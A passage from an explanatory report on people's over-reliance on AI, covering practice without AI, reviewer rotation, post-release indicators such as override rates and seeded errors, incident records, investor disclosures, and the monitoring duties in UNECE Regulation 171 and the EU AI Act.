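The trial by Everett and colleagues gave little support, at least in the short run, to the idea that people are less likely to simply adopt an AI's answer if they give their own first. The stronger reasons for asking doctors to commit to a diagnosis first are that they get practice working it out and that the recorded answer shows how well they do unaided. A hospital could ask for a first answer in a random tenth of cases, which would take far less time than asking in every case. It should also hide these answers from the AI, which might otherwise repeat them.

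When radiologists must record their own answer before seeing the AI's, those in a hurry will type anything to get to it. If a radiologist's first answer is "normal" in nearly every case, or takes three seconds, the safeguard has become a prompt to click through. The hospital can detect this by having an expert score a sample of first answers every few months.

### Scheduled work without AI

Aviation has the longest experience with this safeguard. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a safety alert on manual flight operations after an analysis of flight data found an increase in manual handling errors. The alert encouraged, but did not require, airlines to give pilots opportunities to fly by hand, for example when the workload is low, and to include manual flying in training.

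Flying by hand on a clear, quiet day is good practice for basic control, but it does little for the mental tasks that the pilots studied by Casner and colleagues had more trouble with, such as recognising a failed instrument. Practice should therefore include those tasks, and a simulator is the safest place for the hard ones. People who choose their own practice will tend to pick easy cases or put off difficult work until the AI is available again.

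The medical evidence doesn't show how much practice without AI is enough. Doctors in both the Japanese and the Polish colonoscopy studies kept working without AI part of the time, but detection without it fell only in the Polish study.

The cost can be larger than it looks. Take the earlier example, in which doctors find adenomas in 34% of patients with AI and 28% without it, and in only 22% without it if they get out of practice. Suppose that switching the AI off for one patient in ten is enough to keep the unaided rate at 28%. While the AI is available, this practice lowers the overall detection rate by 0.6 points (10% of 6). During an outage it raises the rate by 6 points. If *s* is the share of patients set aside for practice and *q* the share affected by outages, the hospital finds more adenomas overall only when:

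*q* > *s* / (1 + *s*)

With *s* at 10%, outages would have to affect more than about 9% of patients, which is a lot for hospital software. The true threshold is lower, because the calculation leaves out growths that the software misses but a well-practised doctor would catch. Even so, the result is a good reason to practise on recorded examinations, where no patient loses the benefit of the AI.

### Rotation of reviewers

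Rotating reviewers before they tire might help with fatigue within a session, like the decline in Anthropic's test of permission prompts. But even early in a session, the testers let through about five in six dangerous commands.

Rotating reviewers is much less effective against habits that they all share. If every reviewer has learned that the AI is nearly always right, the next one will expect the same. Knowledge is also lost in rotation, since each new reviewer has to find out what has been happening. Reviewers may also check less because they assume that the next person will find anything they miss. Rotating people between reviewing AI output and doing the same work by hand avoids some of these problems, because it gives them practice as well as rest.

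### What to track after release

Five indicators can reveal changes in users, whether in a carmaker's operation phase under ISO 21448 or in an office, and each can mislead:

| Indicator | Warning sign | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate: the share of outputs that people reject or correct | It falls | The system makes fewer errors |
| Time spent per review | It falls while the work stays as hard | Practice has made people faster |
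| Share of seeded errors caught | It falls | The new seeded errors are harder |
| Periodic performance without the system | It falls | The cases are harder, or people make less effort |
| Near misses: errors that passed review but were stopped before they did harm | They rise | People report them more readily |

The override rate is the easiest to collect and the easiest to misread. Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs a month and reviewers reject only outputs that are really wrong. The override rate then halves. The figures are invented:

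| | Errors made by the AI | Share caught | Override rate | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At release | 50 | 80% | 4% | 10 |
| Later: the AI is better | 25 | 80% | 2% | 5 |
| Later: the reviewers are less careful | 50 | 40% | 2% | 30 |
| Later: both | 40 | 50% | 2% | 20 |

A manager who sees only the fall from 4% to 2% can't tell whether errors reaching customers have halved or tripled. A seeded-error test estimates the share of errors that reviewers catch. If reviewers catch 40% of seeded errors and correctly reject 20 outputs, the AI probably made about 50 errors (20 ÷ 0.40). This estimate will be too low if the seeded errors are easier to spot than real ones or make reviewers more alert.

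Alternatively, an expert can recheck a random sample of approved outputs. In a sample of 300, the expert would find one or two errors on average if the AI had improved, and about nine if the reviewers had become careless. This takes more time per month than a seeded test, but it uses real errors and doesn't make the reviewers more alert than usual.

Average review time hides the worst reviews, so a better measure is the number of approvals that came too fast for anyone to have read the material. Companies should avoid making this count a target, because once staff know that managers track review time, some will leave the page open while they do something else.

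Near misses are useful to track because they are more common than accidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that established high-risk industries collect them systematically, while no widely adopted system does so for AI. An inattentive reviewer will not report a near miss, so the count should come from another source. It could include emergency braking while a car's driver assistance is on, or wrong drugs that patients return to a pharmacy unopened.

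Before release, the company should decide how it will respond to each change in the measures it monitors. For example, if the share of seeded errors caught falls by 10 percentage points, the company could run the next withdrawal test early and pause the rollout to new teams until the results are in.

### Why incident records miss slow harms

If a doctor's unaided adenoma detection rate falls from 28% to 22% over a year, then on days without the software, six more patients in every hundred go home with an adenoma that the doctor would have found before. Nobody can tell when the harm began or which patients it affected, and the logs show no malfunction because the software worked as designed.

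Incident databases are designed to record events. One of them, the AIAAIC Repository, defines an incident as a "sudden" event that becomes public, according to Sidhu and colleagues. They list deciding when an incident begins and ends, and counting harm that is spread across many people, as open problems. They also point out that providers may be unable to detect diffuse harm, in which case its discovery depends on reports from those affected. People can't report harm they don't know about, such as a growth that went undetected.

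Even when a record exists, it may focus on the wrong things. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that incident analyses tend to document the harm more than the design decisions that led to it. For an intended-use hazard, those decisions are often the only thing anyone can change.

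### What companies disclose to investors

Companies listed in the United States must tell investors in their filings about risks that matter to their business. In November 2026, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues tested in *Whose Risks Count?* whether these filings had covered the kinds of harm that later occurred. They collected 9,001 AI incidents and 18,229 filings by 328 companies, and used AI models to sort both into the 24 risk types of the MIT AI Risk Repository. For 1,901 of the incidents, a company involved had filed both before and after the incident.

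In half of the 1,901 cases, no company involved named that type of risk either before the incident or in its next filing. In 44.5%, a company named it both before and after. Only 5.2% of the incidents involved a risk type that a company first named afterwards, so companies rarely seem to add a risk because of their own incidents.

Companies never disclosed between 55% and 64% of incidents in each of five risk types, including "overreliance and unsafe use". The undisclosed share for the five types together fell from 76% before 2024 to 30% since. Tesla named the risk of overreliance and unsafe use as early as February 2016 and regularly discloses it for driver assistance, but Alphabet, Meta and Snap have mostly not done so for their chatbots. Companies also tend to describe their own losses. For 35 of the 38 disclosed incidents in the wider category of human-computer interaction, they named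 only themselves as harmed in the relevant passages.

The study is good evidence about which risks companies regard as financial, but much weaker evidence about how common over-reliance is, because the incidents come mostly from press reports and the filings exclude private companies such as OpenAI. A filing counts as a match even if it only mentions the type of risk, so the true level of useful disclosure is probably lower. Allmendinger and colleagues stress that failing to disclose a risk is not necessarily illegal.

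Their published codebook has a label for harm that arises within a system's intended purpose, but this label alone can't isolate intended-use hazards because it includes harm from the system's errors, bias or design. It would apply both when a chatbot gives wrong medical advice and when a doctor loses a skill by using a correct tool. Researchers could identify intended-use hazards more accurately by combining it with another of the codebook's labels, which records whether harm first arose in the system's output, in people's interaction with it or in society.

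That combination would still miss some cases, because each incident gets only one risk type. The codebook assigns a car's wrong action to "lack of capability or robustness". A crash in which the car failed to brake and the driver had stopped watching, as in San Antonio, could therefore count only as a system failure.

### Who has to act: driver assistance

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts the body that writes vehicle rules for many countries, though the United States does not use its approval system. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers systems that steer and control speed while the driver supervises. Its introduction describes the hazard that drivers trust a better system more and, over time, supervise it less.

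Carmakers must monitor whether drivers have their hands on the wheel, their eyes on the road, or both. The car must warn a driver who seems disengaged and eventually stop if the driver doesn't respond. According to the regulation, current technology can't directly detect a driver whose eyes are on the road but whose mind is elsewhere.

Manufacturers also have to monitor the system in service. They must report safety-critical events immediately and submit regular reports at least once a year, according to *Navigating DCAS Regulations*, a guide by Applied Intuition, which sells testing software. A safety-critical event is a collision that happens while the system is on and either sets off an airbag or similar device or injures someone badly enough to need medical help. "On" includes standby, so a crash still counts if the system stops steering just before impact but stays on standby. A crash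 with the system off doesn't count, even if the driver crashed for lack of practice.

GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a 02 series of amendments* (April 2026) would strengthen the monitoring of disengaged drivers and cover periods in which the car doesn't ask for hands on the wheel. Longer periods without such requests could make drivers less attentive, so the value of the change will depend on how well the stronger monitoring works.

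### Who has to act: the EU AI Act

Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime, and to check that they still meet the Act's requirements. Those requirements include the human oversight that Article 14 describes. A regulator could therefore reasonably ask whether supervisors still catch errors after a year, but Article 72 does not mention users' skill or attention.

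Providers must also report serious incidents to the authorities, within 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days otherwise. The definition covers an "incident or malfunctioning", so an incident can count even if the system is not faulty. But Sidhu and colleagues note that the definition requires actual harm, which excludes near misses, and gradual harm rarely produces an event to report.

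The 2026 amendment has made the timing complicated:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The Act's general application date, which the amendment left unchanged |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template |
| 2 December 2027 | Main duties begin for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | Main duties begin for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
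| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the dates for the main duties and for public authorities. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) gives the unchanged general date, and a law firm's summary, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives the deadline for guidance.

The amendment postpones the rules on classification, design and providers' main duties, but not the chapter on monitoring after release. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* concludes that monitoring and incident reporting have applied to AI in some regulated products since 2 August 2026. This may have little effect for now, because the rules for classifying products as high-risk don't apply until 2028.

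Other high-risk systems already on the market when the main duties begin are covered only if their design later changes significantly. A change in users' behavior alone does not bring a system under these duties. For example, a hiring tool released in 2026 could stay outside them even if recruiters had stopped questioning its recommendations by 2029.

### What remains voluntary

None of these rules expressly requires a seeded-error test, a withdrawal test or a published record of how users' performance changes. Such tests are also optional under the EU's code of practice for the most advanced general-purpose models. The AI code reviewer in the earlier examples would probably not count as high-risk, so its provider would not have to monitor it under Article 72.

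In the United States, NHTSA's guidance on the design of driver-assistance controls and displays is almost a decade out of date, according to Mueller and colleagues. The IIHS now rates carmakers' safeguards, which puts some commercial pressure on carmakers, but they can ignore a poor rating. Office software has no comparable rating, so the employer is often the only party with both the access and a reason to measure what happens to its staff. It can make these tests a condition of purchase and ask the provider for the data on overrides and review times that it can't collect itself.
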